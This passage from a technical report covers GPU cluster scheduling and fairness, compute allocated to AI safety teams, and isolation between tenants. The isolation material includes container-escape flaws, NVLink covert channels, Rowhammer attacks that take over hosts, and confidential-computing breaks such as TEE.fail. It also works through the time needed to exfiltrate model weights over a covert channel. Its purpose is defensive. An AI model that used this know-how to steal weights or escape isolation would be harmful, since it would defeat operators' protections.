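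Gang scheduling prevents the deadlock by placing either all of a job's processes or none. Kubernetes' built-in gang scheduling reached beta, one step before general release, with version 1.37 in September (Kubernetes, 2026). This version queues the whole group as a single entry, whereas earlier ones queued each pod separately. The feature is still off by default. Kubernetes' *Gang Scheduling* notes that the minimum number of pods applies only at the start. If some pods disappear later, the rest can keep their GPUs without being able to continue.

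Kueue handles that case with a time limit. If a job's pods are not all ready in time, Kueue removes the job, releases its quota and puts it back in the queue. A separate limit covers the wait for a replacement after a node fails. Kueue's *All-or-nothing Scheduling* calls this approach a heuristic, because a job can still start partially and waste GPUs until the limit expires. Operators can also have Kueue admit jobs one at a time, each waiting until the previous one is ready.

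Slurm normally finds all of a job's nodes before starting it. In its manuals, "gang scheduling" instead means that jobs take turns on the same hardware.

### Filling the time before a large job starts

A scheduler that waits for 96 free nodes has to keep some of them empty while it collects the rest. Suppose a 96-node job is at the head of the queue on the example cluster. Forty nodes are free, another job will release 56 in five hours, and the last 32 are busy for days. If the 40 free nodes simply waited, the laboratory would lose

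40 nodes × 8 GPUs × 5 hours = 1,600 GPU-hours

Backfill lets lower-priority jobs use GPUs that are idle until a higher-priority job starts, provided they will finish by then. A two-node evaluation job with a three-hour limit can start at once, while one with an eight-hour limit has to wait. Under the rule in Slurm's *Scheduling Configuration Guide*, a job may jump ahead only if this doesn't delay the expected start of any higher-priority job.

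Slurm calculates expected start times from the time limits that users give. If the job on the 56 nodes has a ten-hour limit but finishes in five, Slurm will have planned the large job's start for ten hours from now. It may then start an eight-hour job on the free nodes, which delays the large job by three hours. Slurm can kill a job that exceeds its limit, so users have good reason to ask for extra time, but not far too much, because a job with a short limit fits into more gaps.

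Backfill also takes a lot of computation when the queue is long. NERSC, a US national computing centre, considers only the first 100 jobs for each combination of user, account and service level. Slurm plans one day ahead by default, but the recommended window is at least as long as the longest permitted job. With a shorter window, small jobs could keep starting ahead of a pretraining run that needs most of the cluster. But if the longest permitted job lasts a month, the scheduler has to plan a month ahead, using estimates that will often be wrong.

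### Choosing which nodes

Two sets of 16 nodes with equally fast GPUs may train a model at different speeds, because nodes in the same rack usually exchange data over fewer switches than nodes on opposite sides of the building. A scheduler with topology-aware placement takes this into account when it picks nodes.

Suppose the example cluster has eight racks of 16 nodes, with two nodes free in each. A 16-node job can't start in a single rack, although 16 nodes are free across the cluster. If the job would take 10 hours in one rack and 12 when spread out, waiting up to two hours for a single rack is worthwhile. Slurm users can limit the number of switches a job spans, but by default the job waits no more than five minutes for such a placement.

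Version 1.37 of Kubernetes has an alpha feature that applies such limits at several levels. A user can ask for a whole job to stay in one zone of the cluster and for each group of workers to stay in one rack. The scheduler tries zones first, then looks for racks inside each one. This suits a reinforcement-learning job, whose training and text-generating parts each need fast internal links.

Quotas also don't account for free GPUs being scattered across nodes. In an example from Kueue, a cluster has four free GPUs on each of two nodes, and a team with enough quota asks for eight GPUs on one node. If Kueue counts only the total, it admits the job, which then waits indefinitely for a node with eight free GPUs. With topology-aware scheduling switched on, Kueue checks that the job fits on the available nodes before it commits the quota. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant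 MIG-based Clouds* (Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025) shows that the same problem exists on a smaller scale when operators divide single GPUs into slices.

### What it costs to stop a running job

If a job is too urgent to wait, the scheduler can preempt others. The loss is roughly

lost GPU-hours = GPUs × (time since last checkpoint + time to restart)

Stopping a 512-GPU job 30 minutes after it last saved its weights loses 256 GPU-hours of work, not counting the restart. If the laboratory did this to run a one-hour evaluation on two nodes, it would lose 16 times as much work as the evaluation performs. The other 496 GPUs would also sit idle unless smaller jobs could fill them.

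Warning a job before killing it reduces the loss. Slurm's *Preemption* describes a grace time between the signal to finish and the signal that kills the job. If saving a checkpoint takes five minutes and the grace time is long enough, the 512 GPUs lose about 43 GPU-hours instead of 256. The default grace time is zero, so administrators have to set one, and the training program has to respond to the first signal by saving a checkpoint.

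Slurm can cancel the stopped job, put it back in the queue or suspend it. A suspended job stays in memory, which suits training poorly because a large model may leave little for other jobs. Suspending a job also leaves one team's weights on a node where another team's job is running.

The scheduler should also choose carefully which jobs to stop when another needs space. Suppose an eight-node job needs space, and the scheduler could stop jobs of two, four and eight nodes. If it started with the smallest, it would stop all three, because the first two free only six nodes. Slurm reorders the candidates and stops only the eight-node job. Before version 1.37, Kubernetes could remove a single pod to make room for another, even when the owner had asked it to stop the group only as a whole. On a 96-node run with one pod and eight GPUs per node, this could have left 760 GPUs waiting for the missing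 eight.

DeepShare scores each set of jobs it could stop. For a single job that hasn't been interrupted before, the score is 1 divided by its predicted remaining hours. A job with ten hours left scores 0.1 and one with an hour left scores 1, so DeepShare stops the longer one. It adds a penalty for jobs it has already interrupted. This protects work that is nearly finished, but the formula doesn't include how many GPUs a job holds or when it last saved a checkpoint, the two largest factors in how much a big training run loses when it is stopped.

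### Fairness across several resources

Schedulers also need a standard of fairness for jobs that use different mixtures of hardware. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes comparing users by their dominant share, which is the largest fraction a user has of any one resource. The scheduler then makes these shares as equal as possible.

Their example has nine processors, 18 gigabytes of memory and two users. Each of A's tasks needs one processor and 4 gigabytes, so A's dominant resource is memory, at 4/18 per task. Each of B's tasks needs three processors and 1 gigabyte, which makes processors B's dominant resource, at 3/9 per task. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, the method makes both numbers as large as possible while keeping

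*x* + 3*y* ≤ 9 (processors)

4*x* + *y* ≤ 18 (memory)

4*x*/18 = 3*y*/9 (equal dominant shares)

The answer is *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. A gets three processors and 12 gigabytes, and B gets six processors and 2 gigabytes, so each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that the method has four properties. The example illustrates them if users can run fractions of tasks.

| Property | Meaning | In the example |
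|---|---|---|
| Sharing incentive | Nobody does worse than with an equal split of the hardware | An equal split would allow only 2.25 tasks for A and 1.5 for B |
| Strategy-proofness | Nobody gains by lying about what a task needs | If A claimed two processors per task, A would get 2.25 tasks instead of 3 |
| Envy-freeness | Nobody would prefer somebody else's allocation | A could run half a task with B's allocation, and B could run one with A's |
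| Pareto efficiency | Nobody can gain unless somebody else loses | All nine processors are in use |

These proofs assume that half the resources let a user do half the work. That is reasonable for many small tasks but not for gang-scheduled training. If two teams with equal rights each want to run a 96-node job on the example cluster, equal dominant shares would give each team 64 nodes and neither job could start, leaving them in the same deadlock as before. The division also isn't Pareto efficient, because the laboratory could move 32 nodes from one team to the other so that the second team could run its job without leaving the first any worse off.

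A practical version of the method handles whole tasks and gives the next one to whoever has the smallest share. It would start one of the two jobs, which avoids the deadlock but leaves one team with 75 percent of the cluster and the other with none, possibly for weeks. The method was designed for clusters where tasks finish often, which lets the scheduler correct an imbalance quickly.

Dominant Resource Fairness treats all GPUs of the same type as interchangeable, so it would count 16 nodes in one rack and 16 scattered nodes as the same allocation. Comparing dominant resources also doesn't help much, since GPUs are the dominant resource for almost every training job.

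### Fairness measured by finishing time

Mahajan, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) responded with *Themis*, a scheduler that compares when jobs finish instead of how many GPUs they hold. For each job, it estimates

ρ = finishing time on the shared cluster / finishing time on the owner's equal part of the cluster

A ρ of 1 or less means the owner loses nothing by sharing. Suppose a job would take 10 hours on its owner's part of the cluster. On the shared cluster, it waits an hour and then takes 12 hours because its nodes are far apart. Its ρ is 13/10, or 1.3, even if it received the right number of GPUs, because queueing and bad placement both raise ρ.

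Themis offers available GPUs to the jobs with the worst values of ρ. These jobs bid by reporting what their ρ would become with each possible set of GPUs, and an arbiter picks the winners. The arbiter withholds part of what they win so that honest bidding is the best strategy. Jobs only lease the GPUs, so the arbiter can offer them again later. Its developers reported that, in tests with a production trace, Themis was more than 2.25 times fairer than other schedulers by this measure.

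Finish-time fairness still can't satisfy everyone when jobs are very large. Suppose the two 96-node jobs each need 10 days. Neither could run on half the cluster, so the scheduler has to use a hypothetical running time for comparison. If it assumes the same work would take 15 days on 64 nodes, running the jobs one after the other gives ρ values of 0.67 and 1.33. Alternating between the jobs doesn't help, because one of them can't finish before day 20 under any schedule. Somebody at the laboratory therefore has to decide whose project comes first.

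The estimates are another weak point, because a researcher often doesn't know how long a training run will last. She may stop it early if the results are bad or extend it if they are good.

### How users game the scheduler

People who compete for GPUs learn how the allocation rules work and can exploit them. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a large search company that gave dedicated machines only to users who could promise to keep them busy. Some users added infinite loops to their programs, which raised the utilization statistics without doing any useful work.

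Inflated requests can work on a training cluster too. Slurm's size factor gives larger jobs higher priority by default, so asking for 20 nodes instead of 16 can move a job up the queue. The proof that dominant resource fairness is strategy-proof offers little protection, because gang-scheduled jobs don't meet its assumptions. Under DeepShare's measure of fair share, the evaluation team would gain nothing by claiming to need 500 GPUs. But it could still request its full quota of 64 for jobs of little value, and the scheduler would treat it as underserved whenever it held fewer.

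Idle reservations are harder to deal with. A researcher who has waited a day for two nodes may keep an interactive session open overnight to avoid queuing again in the morning. Leaving 16 GPUs idle for 12 hours wastes 192 GPU-hours. If administrators have assigned GPUs a billing weight, Slurm counts the GPUs she holds toward her team's usage, whether or not she uses them. This lowers the whole team's priority, so much of the penalty falls on her colleagues.

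An operator could automatically end sessions whose GPUs have been idle for an hour. This would free GPUs held by a researcher who has fallen asleep, but users could avoid it by running a meaningless calculation, such as an infinite loop. It might also end the session of someone who is reading an error message before continuing. At a laboratory where people know each other, a review that names the people holding each team's largest idle reservations would probably work better. On a rented cluster, where users are strangers, they are more likely to respond to being charged for the time they reserve.

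### What records from real clusters show

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs run over 75 days in late 2017 on Philly, a Microsoft cluster divided among 14 groups. GPUs assigned to jobs were busy only about 52 percent of the time. Scattered free GPUs, rather than group quotas, caused about 80 percent of the total waiting time.

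Philly's jobs were tiny by current standards, so its numbers are weak evidence about a frontier laboratory. Scattered GPUs have probably become a bigger problem for large jobs, because they now need more nodes in suitable places at the same time.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of records from two Meta Slurm clusters, covering about four million jobs. The clusters had about 24,000 GPUs between them. Meta allowed preemption only after a job had run for two hours, which limited how often researchers lost work soon after starting. One 1,024-GPU job failed repeatedly, restarting 35 times and causing 548 preemptions of other jobs.

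That job had a high priority, so each time it restarted, the scheduler preempted other jobs to make room for it. A saboteur who can repeatedly crash one important job may be able to disrupt hundreds of others without access to any of them. Operators could reduce this risk by limiting a job's right to preempt others after several quick failures.

More recent evidence comes mainly from researchers testing their own schedulers. Wang and colleagues simulated their scheduler, DeepShare, on 23,859 jobs from a trace called Venus and 3,200 jobs from their own organisation. Average GPU utilisation reached 70.58 percent, 29.5 percent better than the strongest comparable scheduler, and the average wait fell by 46 percent. On a real 16-GPU cluster, jobs finished 34 percent sooner on average. DeepShare met the service targets of guaranteed tenants 93 percent of the time.

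The improvement comes partly from predicting how long jobs will take. On the university cluster the researchers studied, 78 percent of users repeatedly submitted similar jobs, and short jobs made up 62 percent of submissions but only 11 percent of GPU-hours. Letting short jobs go first therefore delays long jobs only slightly. DeepShare considers predicted length only after comparing how underserved the teams are, so a wrong prediction can't put a well-served team ahead of an underserved one.

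DeepShare also puts two jobs on the same GPU when they seem compatible. In *AEGIS*, Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karatay Demiray and colleagues (2025) found that careful sharing of this kind finished a set of jobs in 27 percent less time than giving each job its own GPUs. These results are promising for clusters full of small experiments, but they are weak evidence for a laboratory where pretraining jobs already keep nearly every GPU busy. A 16-GPU test also can't show what happens when one job needs 96 nodes.

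### Priority as a policy decision

Every scheduler in these studies relies on people to decide which work matters. At Acme, the Shanghai data centre, evaluation jobs waited the longest even though they needed the fewest GPUs, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*. The operators had reserved most of the cluster for pretraining and given evaluation a lower priority. That choice may have been sensible, but it meant that researchers learned more slowly how good or dangerous a checkpoint was.

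The shares in the fair-share formula are also policy choices. The safety team on the example cluster has an *S* of 0.0625 because someone decided to allot it 64 GPUs. If the managers doubled its share, the formula would move its jobs up the queue without anyone approving them individually. The managers could also leave the share alone and put all pretraining jobs in a higher-tier partition. Slurm would then try to schedule those jobs first, and the safety team's high fair-share score would rarely matter. An outside reader who saw only the official shares would overestimate the team's access to GPUs.

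In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead a new team for this, called Superalignment. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs.

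In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the commitment covered safety work across the entire company. This reading makes the promise much easier to keep, because other teams' work on safeguards for existing products could also count. Both accounts could be true, since a company might spend 20 percent on safety in this broad sense while its superintelligence alignment team waited for GPUs. However, the original announcement tied the compute to aligning superintelligence and also introduced the new team, so the team's members had good reason to expect most of the compute.

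The promise was also unclear about the amount. If the example laboratory had made it with 1,024 GPUs, it could have meant about 205 GPUs throughout the four years, or 20 percent of one year's compute spread over four, which is about 51 GPUs at a time. Either amount would stay fixed as the laboratory grew. If it later had 10,240 GPUs, even the larger amount would be only 2 percent of its compute.

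OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the GPU-hours that would settle the dispute. Its August 2026 statement is more specific about the order of work than the amount. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads to its new environments first, and keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It also promised to keep investing "aggressively in alignment research", but didn't give a share of compute. Its estimate of a 20 percent overhead for monitoring is unrelated to its 2023 pledge.

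Going first can help a safety team a great deal when most other work has stopped. Once the other teams return, its access depends on quotas and priorities again. A laboratory could make a lasting commitment by guaranteeing safety work a quota that pretraining can borrow but must return on demand. Returning it might mean interrupting a large run, so the safety team would probably feel pressure not to ask for it back. The laboratory could reduce that pressure by keeping some of the quota on nodes closed to pretraining, though those nodes would sometimes sit idle.

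Outsiders would still need figures to check such a commitment. The control plane already records GPU-hours for each account, so every quarter a laboratory could publish the percentage its safety teams used. It would first have to explain which jobs it counts as safety work.

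## Keeping jobs apart on one machine

When the scheduler puts two jobs on the same node, the node has to stop each from reading or altering the other's files, memory and GPU data. Operators can choose between several kinds of boundary, which differ mainly in how much the jobs still share. This matters because a flaw in any shared part may let one job reach the other.

### From processes to whole machines

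The simplest way to separate jobs is to run each one as an ordinary process under its own user account. The kernel gives every process separate memory and checks who may open which file. The jobs still share the kernel, the installed software and the network connection. On many Linux systems, users can also see the commands that others are running, which sometimes contain file names or passwords.

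A container gives a job its own view of the file system, the running programs and the network, but all containers on a node share the same kernel. Programs use system calls to get services from the kernel, and Linux has more than 300 of these calls. Docker, a popular container tool, blocks only about 44 of them by default, and a bug in the code behind any of the others could let a job escape its container. NVIDIA warns that runc, the program that usually starts containers, may isolate jobs less robustly than a hypervisor does.

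Operators can strengthen a container with a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the real kernel. Google's gVisor, for example, handles most calls itself and passes a much smaller set to the host, so an attacker normally has to break gVisor before attacking the host kernel. The jobs still share that kernel and the hardware. Programs that make many system calls, such as those that open thousands of small files, run more slowly. gVisor protects the node less from GPU jobs because it forwards many of their commands to Nvidia's driver in the host kernel.

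A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. If a job takes over that kernel, it still has to break the hypervisor to reach other jobs. Jobs in separate microVMs share the hypervisor, the processor and its caches, and the memory chips. Amazon built a microVM system called Firecracker to run customers' short programs on shared servers. A Firecracker microVM starts in about an eighth of a second and needs less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. Amazon designed Firecracker for programs that don't use GPUs, but other systems, such as Kata Containers, can attach one.

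A job that has a whole machine to itself shares no kernel, hypervisor or memory with other jobs while it runs. It still shares the network, storage and control plane, and the previous tenant may have left something behind on the machine.

This order assumes sensible settings. A container with administrator rights on the host can be a weaker boundary than a plain user account, so the elevated privileges at Isambard-AI matter.

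### The flaws in Nvidia's container software

To use a GPU, a container needs access to the device and the host's driver files. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides both as the container starts, and it runs with administrator rights.

In September 2024, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that could give a malicious container access to the node's entire file system. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, so it released another in February 2025. That July, Wiz disclosed a separate flaw, CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that could give a malicious container full control of the node. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments had vulnerable software. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes both flaws.

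Neither flaw depended on the GPU model or on how jobs shared the GPU, so two containers with separate GPUs were still at risk if they ran on the same node. On the example cluster, a container that the evaluation researcher had downloaded could have read a pretraining job's checkpoint from the node's local disk. Wiz advised operators not to rely on containers as their only boundary. If each team's containers had run in a separate virtual machine, the attacker would have taken over that machine but would have needed a second flaw to get out of it.

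### Four ways to share a GPU

A boundary on the processor side doesn't divide the GPU, so operators need to choose a GPU sharing mode as well.

| Mode | What each job gets | What the jobs still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Turns on the whole GPU | Memory chips, caches and driver |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Some of the compute, at the same time as other jobs | Memory chips, caches, driver and a common control program |
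| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Its own compute units and section of memory | Driver, power supply, the link to the processor and some address-translation hardware |
| Whole GPU in one virtual machine | The entire GPU | The host machine and, in some designs, NVLink |

In time-slicing, the GPU switches rapidly between jobs. In Run:ai, Nvidia's scheduling software, each turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default, and a job's data can stay in GPU memory while other jobs run. Each job has its own memory addresses, but basic time-slicing doesn't limit how much memory a job uses, so one job can leave too little for the rest.

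MPS runs several jobs at once on one GPU, which helps when each is too small to keep the GPU busy. On current GPUs, each job has its own memory address space, but a serious error in one job can still stop the others. Nvidia designed MPS mainly for cooperating processes, such as the parts of one program, and it is a poor boundary between people who don't trust each other.

MIG divides the hardware itself. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has seven slices of compute and eight of memory, which operators can combine into at most seven partitions. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, cites work showing that the partitions share a cache of recent address translations. A program in one partition can send a message to a cooperating program in another by using this cache heavily or lightly. *PAGE404* (2026), which concerns attacks on GPU isolation through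 page migration, the movement of blocks of memory, cites MIGraine, a side-channel attack on MIG that uses competition over page faults. Zambianco and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe MIG partitions as fully isolated and as protection against side channels.

An operator can also pass a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The GPU can read and write the host's memory directly, so the host needs a working IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. Without it, a job that controls the GPU's memory accesses may be able to read or change memory outside its virtual machine.

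### Leaks from GPU memory and NVLink

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast store for intermediate results, when they switched between programs. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, one user's program could recover about 181 megabytes of data each time another user queried a language model with seven billion parameters. This was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy.

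The researchers did not find the flaw on Nvidia GPUs. AMD planned a mode that clears the memory and stops programs from running side by side, but administrators would have to turn it on. A laboratory with affected GPUs should turn on that mode, or give each GPU to one user at a time and reset it between users.

Separate GPUs can leak information too. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) demonstrated covert and side channels between GPUs in an eight-GPU Nvidia DGX-1. A program on one GPU can compete for another GPU's cache over NVLink, and the resulting delays reveal information about the work running there. The paper suggests monitoring NVLink traffic for these attacks and dividing shared hardware between users where possible.

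In *NVBleed*, Zhang and Marquez (2025) measured a covert channel between two GPUs at more than 70 kilobits per second, with 4.78 percent of the bits wrong. They also distinguished 18 scientific and deep-learning programs by their effects on NVLink. In those tests, the attacker and victim shared a virtual machine. But the leak also crossed virtual machines on Google Cloud, where they identified what another user was rendering in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with F1 scores above 0.88.

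At 70 kilobits per second, one terabyte of weights would take

8 × 10¹² bits / 70,000 bits per second ≈ 1.14 × 10⁸ seconds

or about 3.6 years. The five-kilobyte page of notes about a secret algorithm would take 0.6 seconds. This channel is therefore a much greater danger to algorithms and passwords than to frontier weights, and it needs a cooperating program on the victim's side. An operator can prevent both kinds of NVLink attack between tenants by giving all the GPUs on the same NVLink network to one tenant.

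### Changing another job's memory

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. This lets the program change data it has no permission to write. Researchers had studied the attack on ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card.

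GPUHammer describes an attack on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, with error correction turned off. It assumes that attacker and victim share the GPU by time-slicing. The attack caused only eight bit flips, but one was enough to cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to under 0.5 percent.

A single flip can do this because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has five bits for its exponent, and the highest of them is worth 16. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 turns an ordinary weight *w* into

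*w* × 2¹⁶ = 65,536*w*

so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect. The researchers also reported the worst result from 50 attempts per model, although eight attempts were usually enough.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stopped this attack. It stores extra bits with the data, which let the GPU repair one wrong bit in each small block and detect two. ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory. MIG also prevented the attack on another tenant's data, because it keeps each tenant's data in a separate part of the memory.

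Later attacks produced many more flips and reached beyond the GPU. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare them on the A6000 with ECC off:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | What the researchers achieved | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged model weights | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host, even with the IOMMU on | Yes |
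| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashed the GPU and took over the host | No |

*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that default BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off, so attacks that need it off are less restricted than they sound.

GPUThor can flip two or three bits in the same block. When ECC detects two flips that it cannot repair, the GPU stops every program and needs a reset. This happened about 23.5 times a day on the A6000, or once every 1.02 hours. If each reset takes 0.3 hours, the share of time lost is

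0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23 percent

Three bit flips can make ECC change data to a wrong value without reporting an error. The researchers found one such case on the A6000 and used it to gain administrator access to the host, even with the IOMMU on. A takeover using double flips worked only with the IOMMU off. Preparation took about four days, and the final attack gained control of memory in less than two minutes.

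Lin and colleagues tested the takeover only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says it works on four workstation cards with ECC on. They rented the other three cards from a provider that didn't let them turn ECC on, but they found many bit flips on those cards with ECC off.

The tests on data-centre GPUs are more relevant to frontier training and more reassuring. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30. Both GPUs use HBM, the stacked memory found in most large training clusters. GPUThor also found no flips on newer workstation and inference cards. These results don't prove that HBM is safe, because a different pattern of reads might cause flips, and the widely used form of ECC would still have trouble with three flips in one block.

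OSG (2026), a consortium that pools research computers, passed on Nvidia's August advice to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, use data-centre products where security matters most, watch for memory errors and review who shares GPUs. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit a takeover of the host, but this is hard to reconcile with the successful attack through a triple flip. An operator who rents out vulnerable cards should assume that a hostile tenant could take over the node, and should keep other tenants off it.

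### Cleaning up after a tenant

Some of these attacks work even when the attacker's and victim's jobs run at different times, so the operator also has to clean a node before another tenant uses it. GPU memory is the quickest part to clean. An A100 can write about two terabytes per second, so overwriting all 80 gigabytes takes roughly 0.04 seconds.

Local disks take much longer to erase. Overwriting 30 terabytes at 3 gigabytes per second would take 2.8 hours, during which the node's eight GPUs might sit idle. An operator can avoid the wait by encrypting each tenant's local files with a separate key and destroying the key afterwards. The old data stays on the disk, but nobody can read it. This works only if the tenant never had a chance to copy the key.

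Firmware is harder to clean because a malicious version can hide that it is still there. In 2019, researchers at the security company Eclypsium described a test on a machine they had rented from IBM's cloud. They made a harmless change to the firmware of the management controller, a small computer that can restart and repair the main one. They returned the machine, rented it again and found the change still there. IBM then began reinstalling this firmware between customers.

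Some damage survives cleaning. After an error that ECC can't repair, the A6000 permanently replaces the affected row of memory with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, and GPUThor used up all eight in one bank within 18 hours. A tenant could therefore return a card that contains no secret data but is no longer reliable. The operator should check each GPU's error and replacement counts before reassigning it, and remove cards whose counts have risen sharply.

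Operators can use secure boot and measured boot to check the software on a cleaned node. Secure boot loads only software with a valid signature. Measured boot records what actually loaded, which helps if someone has stolen a signing key. For each component *c*, a security chip updates its record:

new record = *H*(old record, *H*(*c*))

where *H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one byte of an early component changes the fingerprint and every later record. The control plane compares the final record with the value for a clean node, and can refuse to place jobs on a node where the two differ.

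### How confidential computing works

The operator controls all the boundaries described so far, along with the clean-up. A customer that rents a cluster may also want protection from the operator. Confidential computing is meant to provide this by having the hardware protect data while programs use it.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system with an Intel processor and Nvidia B200 GPUs. In outline, a laboratory could use it to run a model as follows:

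1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. Intel calls this technology TDX.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. The hardware and driver encrypt commands and data on their way between the processor and the GPU, as well as NVLink traffic between GPUs.
3. The processor and the GPU produce signed reports on the software and firmware they are running. This is attestation.
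4. A checking service that the laboratory trusts verifies the signatures and compares the reports with a list of approved versions. It includes a new random number in each request, so an attacker can't answer with an old report.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the virtual machine the key to the encrypted weights. The virtual machine decrypts them inside the protected environment.

The weights reach the rented cluster encrypted, and only an approved workload gets the key. An administrator at the cloud company who copies the virtual machine's memory gets data she can't read. The encryption also protects against a compromised hypervisor and other tenants on the host. The cloud company can still switch the machine off or delete the files.

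Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from code inside the protected environment, so a malicious package in an approved container can still read them. Attestation describes what loaded at the start, so it may miss a program that the container downloads later, as admission control may. Someone also has to review each version before adding it to the approved list, which causes the same delays as signed code.

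### How much confidential computing slows jobs down

Asad and Grunseid tested the same machine with and without confidential mode. The table's row for the older H100 comes from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), in which Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly swapped language models in and out of one GPU.

| Workload | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
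| Inference, adapted software | 1 B200 | Under 1% less output |
| Inference, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Inference, long answers | 4 or 8 B200s | About 1.5% or 3% less output |
| Inference, short answers | 8 B200s | About 14% less output |
| Inference with model swapping | 1 H100 | 31–41% less output |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 10–13% longer steps |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% longer steps |

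The GPU calculates about as fast in confidential mode, but communicating with it takes longer. Each command from the processor took about 12 microseconds more. In one test, the software sent 181 separate commands for each step of text generation, and a step took 6.36 milliseconds in confidential mode, up from 2.64 with the mode off. When the software bundled the commands together, a step took 2.59 milliseconds, up from 2.50. The extra 12 microseconds per command account for only about 60 percent of the slowdown with separate commands, so something else also slowed them.

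Moving data also takes time. The encrypted link carried about 10 gigabytes per second to each B200, so a 140-gigabyte model would take about 14 seconds to load. That delay matters little if the model then runs for a week, but a lot if the operator swaps models every few minutes. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that also identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead.

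Training slows down more because GPUs exchange data at every step and the hardware has to encrypt all of it. Better software can't remove most of this slowdown. If the 768-GPU run on the example cluster normally took 30 days, a 13 percent slowdown would add 3.9 days, or about 72,000 GPU-hours.

The slowdown would probably be larger in practice. The training tests used eight GPUs in one machine, while the example run uses 96 nodes. On the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks direct RDMA transfers between the network card and GPU memory, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually let network cards join the protected environment. Confidential mode also turns off detailed GPU profiling, which researchers use to find out why a training program is slow.

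Asad and Grunseid have a conflict of interest in reporting these figures, because they work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. They do report unfavourable results, including the 39 percent loss, and they changed little besides the confidential mode between paired runs. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works.

### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing that requires opening the server. They placed a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory to record the encrypted traffic, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

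The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same coded text, which gave the researchers patterns to analyse. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can forge a report that a workload is protected when it isn't. They showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation, although they had not broken into the GPU itself. A laboratory's key service could then release the weights to a machine that the attacker can read.

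Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said physical controls, along with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs. These answers fairly describe the products' limits, but customers who bought confidential computing because they didn't trust the operator still have a large gap in their protection. Confidential computing still helps against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but much less against a technician who can open the server or a government that can order the operator to open a rack.

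A customer can reduce the risk by asking where the servers are, who can open them and whether anyone would notice if they were opened. It could also accept reports only from machines at known sites, so that a key stolen from a server elsewhere would not be enough to fake one.

### Why large training jobs take whole nodes

Large training jobs avoid many of these problems because they usually take every GPU in a node, mainly for speed. The eight GPUs can exchange data over NVLink, and the job can use all the node's network cards. Another job that slowed one node could also hold up the other 95 nodes.

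When a job has a whole node to itself, no other tenant shares the kernel, the GPU memory or the node's NVLink connections while it runs. Code that escapes its container would therefore find no other team's job on the same machine. The job's security still depends on its own code and on whatever the previous tenant left behind.

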